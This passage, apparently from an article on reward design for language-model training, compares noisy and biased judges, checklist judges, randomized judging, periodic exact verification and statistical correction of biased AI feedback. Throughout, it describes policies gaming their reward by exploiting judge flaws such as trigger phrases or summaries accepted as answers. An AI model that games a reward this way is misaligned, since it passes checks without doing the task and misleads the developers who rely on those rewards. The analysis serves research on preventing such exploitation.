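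Reward variance measures how clearly a reward model separates responses. Random errors also make scores vary, but without separating good responses from bad ones. The slowdown depends partly on the algorithm. Razin and colleagues used one that, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation. This division would cancel a uniform shrinking of the scores.

Their results also differ from the invented example in timing. Their less accurate reward models were ahead early in training, but in longer runs the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited the models' errors. In the invented example, the less accurate judge wins in the long run because its errors are random. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy alone does not make a good training reward, but it does not show that noise is safer than bias.

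### A checklist judge

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes another case where a judge with lower test accuracy trained a better policy. A language model wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements for each instruction, such as whether a text is in Spanish. A judge then scored each response on every requirement, with help from short programs when a requirement could be checked exactly. On RewardBench, this method was right on 88.5% of reasoning pairs, compared with 98.1% for the reward model Skywork and 97.3% for the reward model ArmoRM. On safety, it trailed both by about 20 points.

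The researchers used each method to choose the better of two responses, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those choices with DPO. The first three benchmarks test how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two compare its responses with another model's.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
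| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist judge | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist judge improved every score, though Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval. This may be partly because RewardBench tests skills, such as recognizing unsafe responses, that these five benchmarks hardly measure.

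The experiment provides little evidence about exploitation, because DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs and the policy could not search for the judge's flaws. An early version of the judge did have a flaw, and trained models sometimes gave an overview of a response instead of the response itself until the researchers added a requirement to answer the request directly.

There is some evidence here that random scatter does little harm. The judge's score for each requirement was the average of 25 sampled scores. Averaging only five gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench, but less consistent gains on FollowBench.

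### Where accuracy does predict results

Accuracy still helps predict training results when judges differ widely. In *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in mathematics and engineering, differences in accuracy among a selected group of verifiers explained 92% to 94% of the variation in the performance of policies trained with them. Training with the best verifier raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 24.8% to 47.1%.

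Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Random errors at a 19% rate would only have slowed learning, so the weaker judges' errors were probably systematic. If less accurate judges usually also have more exploitable flaws, choosing the more accurate judge is a reasonable default. The argument for a noisy judge applies only when a developer has reason to think its errors are random.

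### Drawing verdicts at random

Some developers try to make a judge's biases harder to exploit by randomizing the judging. Suppose one of five judges accepts the phrase from the invented example and the other four reject it. Drawing one judge at random for each verdict gives the phrase an average reward of 0.2, the same as averaging all five verdicts. Drawing one judge takes a fifth as many judge calls but makes each reward noisier. If all five judges accept the phrase, its reward is 1 under either method.

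With GRPO, drawing a judge at random can reduce the effect of a flaw in one judge even when averaging the judges' scores does not. Suppose the policy gives eight responses to a problem that is too hard for it. Seven are wrong answers without the phrase, which every judge rejects, and one contains the phrase. Averaging gives the response with the phrase a reward of 0.2 and the others 0, but dividing by the standard deviation gives that response an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all five judges had accepted it. If the developer instead draws one judge for the whole group, the response gets an advantage of 2.65 one time in five and the group causes no update otherwise, for an average advantage of 0.53. This delays the exploit but does not stop it, because the response with the phrase never scores below the others.

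Sampling can also recover information that is lost when a judge reports only its most likely verdict. Suppose a judge gives a right answer a 90% chance of being correct and the phrase a 60% chance. At temperature 0 it accepts both, so they get the same reward. If the verdict is sampled from these probabilities, their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, and training favors the right answer. Using the probability itself as the reward has the same effect without the sampling noise. Neither method helps if the judge gives the phrase a higher probability than the right answer.

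In the arithmetic experiments, random acceptance protected the policy from the "python" flaw. Egashira and colleagues found that triggers that had caused plateaus, such as "Certainly", also did less damage as the chance of a false reward fell.

Another approach is to vary the judge's instructions. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, can draw a different prompt for each call so that a policy cannot adapt to one wording. This should dilute biases caused by the wording, but the same model still makes every judgment, so its own biases remain. AgentTune also uses a fixed rule, independent of the judge, that caps the score at 0.2 if a response shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved.

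Adding random errors to a biased judge does not remove the bias. Reversing a random fraction ε of its verdicts multiplies every difference in expected reward by 1 − 2ε, including the differences caused by bias. If 30% of the skewed judge's verdicts in the invented example were flipped, the policy would peak at 73% after about 1,050 updates instead of 420, and then decline in the same way.

### How often a trusted verifier must step in

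Mixing works better when one of the verifiers does not have the flaw. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed verifier and an exact one. With the exact verifier used once every ten steps, errors that had caused plateaus only delayed progress. An error that had caused a collapse still led to a decline, though a slower one, and preventing it required using the exact verifier every second step.

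The invented example shows why a collapse takes so many checks. Let f be the share of updates that use the exact verifier. On these updates the phrase earns 0, which is a less than an honest attempt, and on the others it earns 1 − a more. Its average advantage is

$$(1-f)(1-a) - f\,a = 1 - a - f$$

The phrase therefore spreads whenever f is smaller than the honest failure rate, 1 − a. That rate starts at 60% and never falls below 20%, so an exact check on every tenth update cannot stop the spread. An exact check on every second update starts to reverse the spread once more than half of the honest attempts are right.

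In most runs, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer, so the policy learned nothing from the steps it scored, and nearly all further learning came from the exact verifier.

Rentschler and Roberts needed correct answers for only 1% of problems, perhaps because their logarithmic reward, unlike a reward of 0 or 1, put no limit on the loss. In the invented example, subtracting nine points whenever the exact verifier catches the phrase would lower the share of checks required at the start from 60% to 6%. This assumes an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, does not rescale rewards.

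### Noisy people and skewed AI judges

Human raters share biases, as AI models do, so choosing between them means choosing between two biased judges with different amounts of noise. No published experiment seems to have trained one policy on noisy human labels and another on skewed AI labels bought for the same money.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) could help with part of this comparison. It trains a 4-billion-parameter policy against several degraded verifiers while an exact program scores every response, so the gap between training reward and true reward is visible at each step. One verifier is missing one rule and misjudges 10% of all possible cases. The experiment has no human raters, however, and its design works only where a program can define the right answer.

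Noise also makes human labels more expensive to use, because more of them are needed. If 30% of comparisons are reversed at random, 1,000 of them carry about as much information as 160 clean ones. AI labels are cheap enough to collect in far larger numbers.

Developers can combine the two kinds of judge. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that simply mixing a few human labels into many AI labels does not generally remove the bias. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs and an AI judge prefers it in 70%. A mixture of 1,000 human labels and 9,000 AI labels still favors the longer response in 69% of pairs.

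Their method instead has the AI judge label the human-rated pairs as well, and uses the difference to correct the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{AI}}(\text{AI-labeled pairs}) - \big[L_{\text{AI}}(\text{human-rated pairs}) - L_{\text{human}}(\text{human-rated pairs})\big]$$

In the example, the bracketed term measures the AI judge's ten-point bias, and subtracting it brings 70% back to 60%. If the two sets of responses come from different models, the method also reweights the human-rated pairs to resemble the other set.

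This improves on using the human labels alone only if the AI judge agrees with people often enough on individual pairs. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the 1,000 human labels alone. If they disagree on 40%, the standard error rises to 2.0, so adding the AI labels makes the estimate worse than using the human labels alone.

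Xia and colleagues report that their methods performed nearly as well as training on only clean labels in tests on summaries, dialogue and the tone of generated text, though some tests used models in place of human raters. The correction treats human labels as the truth, so it can remove a bias that only the AI judge has, but a preference for length or flattery that people share with the judge would remain in the reward.
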